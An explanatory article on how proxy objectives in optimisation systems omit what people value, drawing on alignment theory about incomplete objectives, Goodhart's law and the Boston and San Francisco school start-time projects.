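# Choosing what to optimise: proxy objectives in deployed systems and feedback from the people who use them

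## How an optimisation system is given its objective

Mathematical optimisation is the search, nowadays by computer, for the plan that scores best on a stated quantity while meeting stated conditions. School districts use it to route buses, delivery firms to order the stops on a van's round, and shops to draw up rotas. Health services use closely related methods to rank patients for scarce treatment. Much of the method comes from operational research (OR), known in the United States as "operations research". Pidd recounts in *The futures of OR* (2001) that the discipline emerged in Britain in the late 1930s, as the country prepared for war, and later spread through much of business and government.

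A computer can rank plans only if somebody first specifies a quantity to compare them by, called the *objective*. The organisation's *broader goal* is usually larger and vaguer. A school district, for example, wants children to arrive safely, on time and ready to learn, at a cost taxpayers will accept. Nobody knows how to combine all of that into one quantity, so the people who build the system use a *proxy objective*, something countable such as the number of buses. Many proxies work well enough, but it is hard to tell when one doesn't. The people best placed to tell are often the *operators* who carry out the plan (drivers, dispatchers, store managers, clinicians) and the *affected people* who live with it (pupils, parents, patients), rather than the people who build the system.

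### The parts of a model

An optimisation model has four parts. The *decisions* are what the planner can choose. In bus routing, they are which bus calls at which stops, in what order and when. The *objective* gives each complete set of decisions a score. The *constraints* are conditions every acceptable plan must meet, such as no bus carrying more pupils than it has seats. The *parameters* are numbers the model takes as given, such as the driving time between two corners, the seconds a bus spends at a stop and the daily cost of a bus. In symbols, the task is to choose decisions x that minimise f(x, p) while keeping g(x, p) ≤ 0, where f is the objective, g the constraints and p the parameters.

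The *solver* is the program that chooses the plan. It can't try every plan, because one bus with 15 stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and a district has many buses. Some solvers calculate a limit on how good any plan within a large group could be, and discard the whole group if that limit falls short of the best plan found so far. Others start from a workable plan, make small changes, such as moving a stop from one bus to another, and keep the changes that improve the score. These small-change methods can handle bigger problems but don't guarantee that the result is the best available. Both kinds of solver compare plans only by f and g, so anything that appears in neither doesn't affect which plan they choose.

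Most of the work happens before the solver runs. Pidd lists six tasks for an analyst who treats OR as pure decision mathematics: identify the decision maker, draw a boundary around the decision, list the possible courses of action, list their possible outcomes, join all this in a model with a measure of value, and then feed in the data and calculate. Only the last task is computation. People choose the boundary and the measure of value, and Pidd asks anyone who calls the result an improvement to say whom it improves things for.

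### Four ways for a plan to be bad

When a plan turns out badly, the fault may be in the solver, a parameter, the constraints or the objective, and fixing one does not fix the others.

A solver fault occurs when the solver returns a plan even though another plan meets the same constraints and scores better on the same objective. More computing time or a better algorithm fixes it. This is the easiest fault to find because finding it doesn't require observing the buses.

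Parameter faults are factual errors in the model. Suppose the model allows 20 seconds at each stop when small children with bags need 60. Over 15 stops the bus falls ten minutes behind, so the plan may be useless even though the objective is sensible. Ackoff and Sasieni's early textbook, *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, warns that an optimum found on a model improves the real system only as far as the model describes that system accurately, so somebody has to check the model against the system. In this case, a person could do that by timing the stops with a stopwatch.

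A missing constraint becomes apparent when the solver produces a plan that nobody would have drawn by hand, such as one that requires a six-year-old to cross a dual carriageway to reach a bus stop. Planners wrote no rule against this because they would never have considered such a plan. Someone then adds the rule and runs the solver again.

The remaining kind of failure is a wrong objective. The solver finds the best plan for the objective it was given, with correct numbers and every rule satisfied, but the people concerned prefer another plan that it could have chosen. More computing power doesn't help and can make the result worse, because a stronger search finds more ways to improve the score by sacrificing whatever the objective leaves out.

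In practice, a missing constraint can be hard to tell from a wrong objective. If rides are too long, a district can either cap them at 60 minutes or add ride time to the objective. With a cap, ride length has no effect on the choice of plan until a ride exceeds 60 minutes, at which point the plan is ruled out however much money it saves. As a rough test, something should be ruled out by a constraint if people would refuse it however much money it saved (a child on the carriageway), and belongs in the objective, with a weight, if they would accept some of it for a large enough saving (a longer ride). Some failures are in none of the four places, such as when a district announces a sound plan two days before term or starts it with too few drivers.

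### What a missing term costs

The following invented example shows what "the wrong objective" means in money. A district carries 1,000 pupils. Plan A uses 20 buses and gives a mean ride of 30 minutes, while Plan B uses 17 buses and gives a mean ride of 42 minutes. Each bus costs $400 a day.

Plan B uses three fewer buses than Plan A, which saves $1,200 a day, but it lengthens the average pupil's ride by 12 minutes, or 12,000 pupil-minutes a day in total. Dividing the savings by the added time gives a break-even price of 10 cents a pupil-minute, or $6 an hour. Plan B is better if the district values pupils' time at less than that, and Plan A is better if it values their time at more. The totals below add the cost of the buses to the cost of the ride time at four possible prices.

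| Price of a pupil-minute | Plan A: 20 buses, 30,000 pupil-minutes | Plan B: 17 buses, 42,000 pupil-minutes | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | $8,000 | $6,800 | B |
| 5 cents | $9,500 | $8,900 | B |
| 10 cents | $11,000 | $11,000 | tie |
| 20 cents | $14,000 | $15,200 | A |

An objective that counts only buses puts the district in the top row. It gives no weight to pupils' time, though nobody in the district may have decided that this time is worth nothing, or even noticed the question. A district that uses such an objective has to protect ride time in some other way, or the system can lengthen rides without penalty.

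Each repair to the objective raises the question of what the new version omits. A price on total pupil-minutes, for example, omits how those minutes are distributed among pupils. The mean ride is 42 minutes if all 1,000 pupils ride for 42 minutes, and also if 900 ride for 35 minutes and 100 ride for 105. The total is the same in both cases, so the price can't distinguish between them, though most parents would. The example also counts only one ride a day. If the same figures hold for the ride home, the break-even price drops to 5 cents.

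### Why omitted things get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, an optimiser consistently pushes down whatever its objective omits. Under those conditions, omitting ride times would tend to make them worse, rather than leaving them to rise in some districts and fall in others by chance.

The set-up has a person, a machine and a world with L attributes that the person values. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. The attributes draw on shared resources, so a state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Past some point, more of one attribute therefore means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't go. The person can change the world only through the machine, which receives a proxy objective that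 includes only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine then changes the world step by step towards the highest proxy score that the resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that designers may not name all L attributes because of mistakes, sources of value that are hard to measure, or the cost of engineering. They compare the problem to contracts, which never cover every eventuality. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield develop that comparison at length and urge researchers to treat such gaps as fundamental and to stop blaming them on poor engineering alone.

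The first theorem is that if the process settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource for an attribute the proxy does include, which would raise the proxy score, so the process can't have finished. In the bus example, a plan isn't optimal if longer rides could still save a bus.

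An omitted attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. The floor may be tolerable, or the gains elsewhere may be worth it. Their second theorem gives the condition under which it does become a disaster. For any given level of utility, there is a set of states that are possible and at least that good. If this set is closed and bounded for every level, however low, which means roughly that a large enough move in any direction leads somewhere impossible or bad, then every proxy that omits something eventually brings utility down to any given level or below it, provided that the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. It holds, for example, when the value of adding to each attribute, per unit of resource, shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases (plus some technical requirements on U and C).

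Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy includes only those two. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventual loss occurs whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

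Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 18, and the squares add up to 90, a little under the limit of 100. The best possible state has 5 of everything, for a utility of 20. Maximising the proxy instead gives about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which raises the proxy score from 6 to about 14.1 but lowers utility from 18 to about 14.1.

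### Two remedies and what they need

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two solutions. One is to limit the machine's impact by requiring it to keep every omitted attribute unchanged while it improves the named ones. If the proxy values the named attributes as the person does, any gain in proxy score is then a gain in utility. But this requires holding steady many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede will probably stay hard.

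The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees very little. In the worst case, the machine destroys a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and the only safe policy is to switch the machine off at once, which gains no utility. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as needed to increase an included one.

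If the machine is efficient, the person can name the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, a ratio Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. Near the current state, trading a less sensitive attribute for a more sensitive one raises utility. As sensitivities change, the person names a different set. Repeating this process guarantees improvement as long as the machine moves slowly compared with the interval between updates and the most sensitive attributes have not all become equal. Combining both remedies, so that the machine trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leaves the rest unchanged, makes the process converge on the best possible state, but requires the assumptions of both.

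A gentler version of the same idea is to apply less optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss limiting optimisation power to protect against misspecified objectives. A district could do this crudely by letting the solver remove no more than two buses a year.

Some of the mathematical assumptions fail in places like a bus depot or a hospital, in ways that make real systems safer than the theorem suggests. Real models have constraints. If the district caps rides at 60 minutes, then 60 minutes is the floor (in the theorem's sense, the worst value allowed), and the second theorem applies only when the floor is low enough. Rides may lengthen towards the cap, and that may be acceptable. Real starting points are also often wasteful. A hand-drawn set of routes may have so much slack that a solver can cut buses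 and ride times together. Since a district runs the solver once or twice a year and then stops, it may stop while everyone is still better off than before.

Other assumptions fail in the opposite direction. The theorem's proxy includes some of the valued attributes and measures them perfectly. Many proxies in use instead measure something that usually goes along with the goal, as the cost of a patient's past care goes along with how ill the patient is, and this adds an error that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also considers one person with one utility function, while a routing plan affects thousands of people whose interests conflict. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Their repeated updates also assume that the person sees the whole state of the world, knows which attribute matters most at that moment, and can react before much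 has changed. New bus routes all start on the same morning, so there are none of the small, corrected steps that the guarantee depends on unless somebody plans for them, for instance by running a trial in part of the district.

Because buses come in whole numbers, many different plans use exactly 17 buses, and an objective that counts buses scores them all the same. Some of these plans may have much shorter rides than others, but which one the district gets depends on details of the solver's search. A second objective could break ties without adding buses.

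### Earlier forms of the idea

Management writers had noticed the pattern in human organisations long before. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, begins by observing that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a sophisticated organisation may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. This is a fair caution against treating every gap between a target and a goal as a mistake, but it applies poorly to solvers. An employee whose bonus depends on A can still know that the boss hopes for B and do some of it, whereas a solver does B only if it happens to help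 with A.

Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that a past statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it, all of which can occur in bus routing.

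*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for luck in the measurement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If a district's estimates of bus driving times are each off by a few minutes at random, a solver that compares thousands of routings will tend to settle on one whose times the district has underestimated. A strong solver therefore amplifies parameter faults more than a careless human planner would.

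*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes a proxy beyond the range where its relationship to the goal holds. Among hand-drawn plans, those with fewer buses may well have been better organised, but it doesn't follow that a plan with fewer buses than any human planner ever attempted would be well organised too. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning.

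In *causal* Goodhart, the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. Similarly, longer bus rides could lead parents to drive, and their cars would slow the buses. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with their own aims, such as drivers who record longer stop times once those records determine how much slack they get.

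*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional effects do not seem to be what the original law was about. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage to expect depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long. This is a problem for a planner because the tail consists of rare, extreme plans, about which past records provide the least information.

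The best-known criticism from within operational research came from one of the field's founders, Ackoff, whose paper *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) faulted the discipline's concept and practice of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. As Pidd summarised the complaint two decades later, practitioners had begun changing problems to fit their favourite techniques, while managers faced what Ackoff called messes, tangled situations in which many people hold conflicting objectives. Ackoff wanted planning *with* people rather than *for* them, though he accepted mathematical methods for tactical jobs such as scheduling. Pidd thinks Ackoff was right that messes needed a different approach, but probably wrong to imply that heavy mathematics had little part in strategy, since whole industries went on to set prices with large optimisation models.

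School bus routing is more than a tactical problem because someone has to decide how much a pupil's time is worth. Churchman, Ackoff and Arnoff, in their older textbook *Operations Research*, held that people often can't formulate the overall problem in advance, and that solving one stage shows them what to do next. This is close to what specialists now call *interactive optimisation*, in which people inspect a proposed plan and say what is wrong with it, and an analyst changes the model and solves it again.

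### Performance figures and reports from the ground

Suppose the invented district adopts plan B. The system's report correctly shows 17 buses in use, $1,200 a day saved and every constraint satisfied. The report would be the same whether the mean ride were 35 minutes or 55, because it uses only the quantities in the objective and the constraints, and neither includes ride time.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's notation, the proxy score is a function of the named attributes only, so changing the omitted ones doesn't affect it. The score keeps rising while utility falls, and anyone who judges the system by its score sees steady progress. Comparing the forecast with the outcome, as Ackoff and Sasieni recommend, is a good way to catch parameter faults, but it doesn't reveal this problem if the comparison uses the same measure. The district, for example, forecast 17 buses and got 17. To learn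 about ride times, somebody has to collect data that the model doesn't use, and to do that they must already suspect that ride times matter.

Operators can notice what an objective omits without first suspecting that something is missing. A driver sees the whole morning, including what no one chose to record. She notices that the youngest children are asleep by the last stop, that one stop has no pavement, and that the timetable can't be kept. In the theorem's terms, she directly observes some of the omitted attributes, though only on her own route. Repeatedly updating a proxy depends on this information.

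Organisations often discard the information in people's objections to a plan. According to Pidd, this happens when people think of operational research as decision mathematics. They assume that a rational analysis without mistakes must give the correct answer, so anyone who disagrees must have misunderstood it. They then treat implementation as selling the plan and disagreement as irrational, and implementation often fails. This reasoning fails if the objective is wrong, because a flawless analysis of the wrong objective produces a plan that people are right to dislike.

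Reports from drivers and families have their own defects. A complaint that "the children get home too late" could result from any of the four faults. The solver may have missed a better route, the stop times may be wrong, a limit may be missing, or the objective may give ride time no weight, and somebody has to find out which before changing anything. A driver sees 50 pupils out of 1,000 and can't tell whether a shorter route for hers would mean a longer one for others. She may also have her own reasons for wanting an easier round. Families who complain loudly aren't always the ones with the longest rides. Even an accurate report that rides have become too long doesn't establish whether a pupil-minute is worth four cents or forty, and the district needs that figure to choose between 17 buses and 20.

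## School start times in Boston and San Francisco: one plan rejected, one adopted

One school bus can serve three schools in turn if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but if all three start at 8:30, the district needs three buses. The timetable therefore largely determines how many buses a district has to pay for, and many American districts stagger their start times for this reason.

The timetable also affects teenagers' sleep. Their body clocks shift during puberty, which makes it hard for them to fall asleep early, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they start school no earlier than 8:30. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, cite a federal report that only 17.7% of American high schools comply. A district with a fixed number of buses can usually move its high schools later only by moving other schools into the early slot. Some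 neighbourhoods then get worse times than others, and every change disrupts the work shifts, childcare and after-school jobs that families have arranged around the old times. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) describes these problems as one reason many districts find the 8:30 recommendation impractical.

Martin worked with Arthur Delarue on school start times in both cities. Boston withdrew its plan within weeks of announcing it. San Francisco adopted one in 2021, after the researchers had changed their method because of what happened in Boston.

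### Routing Boston's buses

By 2017 Boston was spending about $2,000 per pupil a year on transport, the most of any district in the country, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). The city's streets are narrow and congested, many pupils have special needs, and some schools draw pupils from more than 20 postal districts under the city's school choice policy. Staff planned routes by hand for 125 public schools and over 80 private and charter schools. The district published anonymised data and held a competition, which Dimitris Bertsimas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won with Delarue and Martin, then his doctoral students.

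Their routing program starts by assigning pupils to stops. Each pupil has a list of acceptable stops, which can exclude any that require crossing a main road. For a pupil who needs collection at home, the list contains only the home. The program minimises the number of stops plus a weight times the total walking distance.

Next it builds bus trips for each school separately. A quick randomised procedure generates many possible trips within the bus's capacity and the maximum ride time. The solver then picks a set of trips that covers every stop while minimising a weighted sum of the number of trips and the total time pupils spend on board. Giving more weight to time on board shortens rides but requires more buses. The program keeps several sets for each school, produced with different weights.

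It then chooses one set of trips for each school, considering the whole city at once. A bus on a short trip is free sooner to serve another school, so the set that uses the fewest buses for one school can require more buses across the district. In tests on invented districts, the number of buses fell by 20% when the program had two sets per school to choose from instead of one. Finally, the solver plans each bus's morning and afternoon itineraries together.

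The travel times came from Google Maps, and the model treated them as fixed, so it did not account for accidents or snow. The researchers therefore required buses to reach school 10 or 15 minutes before the start, although unloading might take only three. The extra minutes reduced the risk that pupils would be late or that the bus would start its next trip late. This was a correction to a parameter, which can be made by timing buses and drawing on experience of traffic.

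The computed routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. The district could have removed all 120 surplus buses at once, but it removed 50 in the first year to keep the transition smooth. It still saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project in an operational research journal, puts the cut at 7% of the fleet and reports that the district used the program for a second year. This part of the project therefore achieved its aim with an objective that counted buses. The cap and the weight on time aboard gave ride times some protection, and the old routes had enough slack for the district to save money without lengthening the average ride.

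### Adding start times to the model

Choosing start times makes the problem much larger, because every combination of times requires a new set of routes. The researchers could not solve the full routing problem for each combination, so they built a proxy for transport cost that a computer can evaluate quickly.

The proxy scores pairs of trips. Δt is the gap between the end of one trip and the start of another, and T is the longest gap at which it is worth using the same bus for both. If one bus can't do both trips, or the gap exceeds T, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores Δt/T − 1, which is −1 when the second trip can begin immediately and rises to 0 as the gap approaches T. If T is 40 minutes, a 10-minute gap scores −0.75 and a 30-minute gap scores −0.25. Adding up the scores for all the trips of two schools gives a total for each pair of start times they might have, and the solver looks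 for the timetable with the lowest overall total.

Bertsimas and his students found that minimising this proxy put too few schools in the early and late slots, which increased the number of buses when the proxy was meant to reduce it. This happened because the proxy was based on pairs of schools, whereas a bus may serve three. They fixed it by adding a term that rewards spreading start times across the morning. They could find this fault themselves by running the full routing program on the result and counting the buses, but there was no such check for the things families cared about.

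The program starts from an arbitrary timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats until it can find no further improvement. On invented districts, changing one school at a time gave nearly the best results the researchers could find, provided they tried several starting points. In Boston, a timetable chosen to reduce the number of buses would have needed 450, 15% fewer than the new routes needed with the old start times.

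The same method can include many other goals. Each timetable gets a score c_k on each goal k, the district chooses a weight w_k for that goal, and the solver minimises the sum of w_k × c_k. Some goals depend on one school's time, such as penalising a high school that starts before 8:00. Others depend on two schools' times, such as preventing large neighbouring high schools from finishing simultaneously and crowding the same station. For fairness, the model can penalise the squared difference between two groups' average scores.

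### How the district chose its goals

In autumn 2016, before it settled on weights, Boston invited families and school staff to rate each quarter-hour start time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, then averaged them by school, counting parents twice as much as staff. This gave a preference score for any timetable.

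They plotted this score against the number of buses in a *trade-off curve*. Each point on the curve is a plan that nobody can improve on one measure without making it worse on the other. The curve shows how much one measure worsens when a change of plan improves the other, a figure that was missing from the invented bus example. It doesn't identify the best plan. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the district had never before been able to see or quantify any of the trade-offs involved in setting start times.

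Satisfying more parents was expensive. A second-hand summary by Best Practice AI describes two plans, one with 455 buses and 37% of parents satisfied and the other with 935 buses and 56% satisfied. The second plan costs about $48 million more, or about 25 more buses and $2.5 million for each additional percentage point. Parents generally preferred start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but every possible time at every school had supporters and critics.

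The district therefore stopped trying to optimise the preference score. Schools with many disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates, which was another reason to distrust the score. Maximising it would have meant relying on the answers of the families who found it easiest to reply.

The district instead used broader goals, drawn from an engagement process that had also begun in 2016. It wanted as many high school pupils as possible to start after 8:00 and as few elementary pupils as possible to finish after 4:00. Schools with many special education pupils would get priority, the savings would go to classrooms, and the results had to be equitable. Few people would object to these goals, but none of them depended on a school's existing start time. A plan was therefore not penalised for moving a school from 9:30 to 7:15, however much that disrupted families.

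The discarded preference score might have captured some of the disruption, since a parent who has arranged her life around 9:30 may well give 7:15 a low rating. But it would have measured it badly, because asking parents which time they would like is different from asking how hard a change would be for them. At one elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of the parents named 7:30 as their favourite.

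### The vote and the withdrawal

In December 2017 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for a policy of optimising all future start times for the agreed criteria. Families learned their own school's new time only when the timetable came out that same month, nine months before the change was due.

The timetable was a great improvement by the district's criteria. The share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 fell from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 fell from 33% to 15%. The researchers and district staff expected it to save a further $12 million a year, and other estimates were as high as $18 million. It was also fairer by the district's measure. Under the old times, which had hardly changed since 1990, elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and poorer high school pupils were more likely than others to start before 7:30.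 *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, cites the district's own analysis, which shows about 54% of each major racial group starting between 8:00 and 9:00 under the new timetable, compared with 39% of white pupils, the best-placed group, under the old one.

The timetable also changed the start times of about 85% of schools, with a median change of one hour and some changes of two hours or more. The sources don't give figures for families, but Goodman describes households that would have had to manage up to three bus schedules and spend 90 minutes getting all their children off in the morning. Parents of young children objected to the early starts and to the cost of care after an early finish. Parents of teenagers said a later finish would interfere with jobs and sport.

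More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the timetable, and five city councillors asked the committee to delay it. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Two weeks after the vote, the district announced that it was shelving the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. In 2019, Bertsimas and his students described this as a delay to allow time to adjust the weights and constraints, but the district did not implement the timetable.

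Boston continued to use optimisation after it rejected the start-time plan. K-12 Dive reported that the MIT team kept working on routing to help the district improve its transport. *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, by Bertsimas and Delarue, reports that in the summer of 2021 Boston used a simplified version of a later model to compare the costs of different ways of assigning pupils to summer schools.

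### Why the Boston plan failed

One explanation is that the objective left out the disruption caused by changing a school's start time. The optimised timetable left only about 15% of schools at their existing times, whereas a lottery among the three old slots (7:30, 8:30 and 9:30) would have left about a third. One would expect this from a solver that could choose from more than three start times and gave no weight to a school's current one. In their account, the researchers and district staff also attribute the opposition to the size of the change.

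The model could have taken changes to schools' start times into account. The appendix to the Boston paper shows how to add a penalty whenever a school's new time differs from its old one, and lists this among the possibilities the team explored with the district. The appendix dates from October 2018, though, so it doesn't establish whether anyone tried the penalty before the protests. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) treats the change in start time as the main burden to be shared fairly. It measures that burden by the number of minutes a school's start time moves, in either direction, and compares several ways of dividing it between schools.

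Even with such a term, someone has to choose its form. Suppose one timetable moves four schools by 30 minutes each and another moves a single school by two hours. A penalty on total minutes treats them as equal, at 120 each. Squaring each school's change before adding gives 3,600 for the first timetable and 14,400 for the second, so this penalty favours spreading the disruption more evenly. Neither formula accounts for families with children at two schools, who may mind a new gap between the start times more than the change at either school. To include this, the model would need a term for pairs of schools, weighted by the number of families they share.

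The argument is limited because much of the change was necessary. A city can't move most of its high school pupils out of the pre-8:00 slot without moving most of its high schools, and those moves displace other schools. Goodman quotes district officials who said that the health and equity goals required most schools to change, and she adds that more stability would have meant less equity. Boston needed a second trade-off curve, showing how much of the improvement in sleep, fairness and cost would remain if the district limited changes to, say, 30 or 60 minutes. Bertsimas and his students published a curve of preferences against buses, but not one for disruption. Without it, it is unclear whether a much less disruptive timetable would have achieved nearly as much or only a little.

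Goodman puts more weight on the process. The consultation included 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff, but it did not show families how the new times would affect their own day or let them try alternatives. District officials had seen many alternatives, since the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought people would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for.

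This seems too optimistic. A mother who understands why her son must start school at 7:15 still has to get him there, and she may object more once she sees that a small change in the weights would have spared him. Goodman herself acknowledges that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however well the district explained it. The better argument for an open process is that families would have objected earlier. People could agree in the abstract that high schools should start later, but only an actual timetable would have prompted them to say that they also cared about stability. Boston published its timetable after the vote, when correcting it looked like backing down.

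An explanation less flattering to the protesters is that the plan took good start times from privileged families, who had the means to stop it. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and Goodman observes that most of the protesters in photographs appear to be white. Bertsimas later said that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". Redistributing start times leaves some families worse off whatever process is used, and the wealthier ones tend to be good at getting heard.

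But this can't be the whole explanation. White pupils as a group would have gained from the plan on the district's own measure, since their share of the 8:00–9:00 slot would have risen from 39% to about 54%. Goodman reports that two civil rights organisations, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, also opposed the plan. They argued that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The district's fairness measure didn't capture this, because it compared the start times that different groups would end up with. The same one-hour move is harder for a parent on a fixed shift than for one who can rearrange her day, so the burden of change can be unequal even when good start times are shared equally.

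That objection is hard to explain as a defence of privilege, and is best explained by the objective's failure to account for the disruption caused by change. The short notice and the single finished timetable made this omission much harder to repair. However, a penalty for change always favours people who do well under the present arrangement. Some of the opposition probably did come from people defending an unfair advantage, and a model that gave every objection equal weight would have protected them too.

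### San Francisco starts from the officials

In 2019 California passed a law barring most high schools from starting before 8:30 and middle schools before 8:00, effective autumn 2022. San Francisco did not comply, and its public schools started at as many as 18 different times. In December 2020, while teaching was online because of the pandemic, the district's chief of operations asked Delarue for help. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025), by Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian, describes their work for the district.

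They begin with a simple mathematical model of how policymakers and researchers depend on each other. The policymakers know what the district needs, but they can't compute a timetable or list every relevant consideration in advance. The researchers can compute a timetable but don't know which considerations matter. Each side has to wait for the other, which Lian, presenting an earlier version of the work, called a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The model implies that reducing this dependence matters more than making either side work faster.

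As a hypothetical example, suppose a timetable takes 20 rounds of revision. In each round, the officials spend a day finding problems in the current draft, and the researchers spend half a day changing the model and solving it again. Each group also takes three days to get to the draft before starting work. A round then takes 7.5 days, and the project takes 150. If the researchers work twice as fast, the project finishes five days earlier. If the officials can make the changes themselves, the project takes only 20 days, because the waiting and the researchers' half-day are no longer needed.

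This is the argument for interactive optimisation in which officials make the revisions themselves. It needs a solver fast enough to use repeatedly in a meeting. The Boston program took about 30 minutes to produce a timetable, which is too long for an official who wants to try several changes in one sitting. For San Francisco, the researchers used a much simpler approximation of transport costs, which reduced the time to tens of seconds. Delarue explains that they wanted timetables that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget, rather than the best one. The loss of precision was tolerable because enrolment changes every year. The Boston paper had already made the same point about its own approximation.

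The program generated a few thousand varied timetables whose transport costs were all close to the lowest it could find. Officials explored them in a Google spreadsheet, where they ticked boxes to impose conditions and saw the best timetables that remained. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the professional association for operational researchers, they could see how each choice affected costs, community preferences and the disruption to existing routines. San Francisco's officials could therefore consider disruption, which was missing from Boston's list of goals, when making their decision.

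Officials who are offered many timetables that cost almost the same, instead of a single optimum, can choose between them based on priorities they have never put into numbers. They may not know they have those priorities until they see a timetable that conflicts with them. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* calls this "objective discovery". It also lets officials update a proxy in small steps before any timetable takes effect.

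By April 2021 the district had settled on start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It also aligned the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together. Restricting schools to three start times probably required few extra buses. In the Boston team's simulations, timetables with many different mid-morning start times needed only 1–2% fewer buses than the best three-slot timetable.

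The new times took effect at all 133 schools in August 2021, a year earlier than the law required, and saved the district over $5 million a year in transport costs. Delarue, Lian and Martin believe this was the first time that optimisation had led an American school district to change its start times.

### What parents thought of the new times

In 2022 the researchers surveyed parents and staff, and a majority approved of the changes. Their paper's abstract describes a survey of approximately 27,000 people, who were elementary school families and staff according to the press release. *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech poster by the student Shrey Patel, analyses only 6,304 responses, 531 of which have no answer to the satisfaction question. The 27,000 may be the number of people invited, which would imply a response rate of about 23%. That is consistent with the poster's finding that rates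 varied from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others.

The average satisfaction in Patel's data was 3.26 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, but it varied widely between groups. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those who got their second and 1.84 for those who got their third. African American respondents averaged 2.98 and American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents 2.90, compared with 3.24 for white and 3.41 for Asian respondents. Even among parents who got their first choice, African American parents were less satisfied than others.

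Schedule changes were linked to lower satisfaction in San Francisco too, with a drop of 0.031 points in Patel's regression for each minute that a school moved later. If that relationship holds for longer changes, a 50-minute move, the distance between two of the new slots, would lower satisfaction by about 1.5 points. That is more than the gap between parents who got their first choice and those who got their second. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a student's analysis of one survey. Still, it suggests that San Francisco made the disruption acceptable to more people but didn't make it painless.

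Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population, which changed the average by at most 0.04 points. Reweighting corrects for having too few answers from a particular group or school, but not for differences in opinion between those who answered and those who didn't within the same group. Satisfaction was slightly lower at schools with higher response rates, so unhappy parents may have been keener to reply. If so, the average understates approval.

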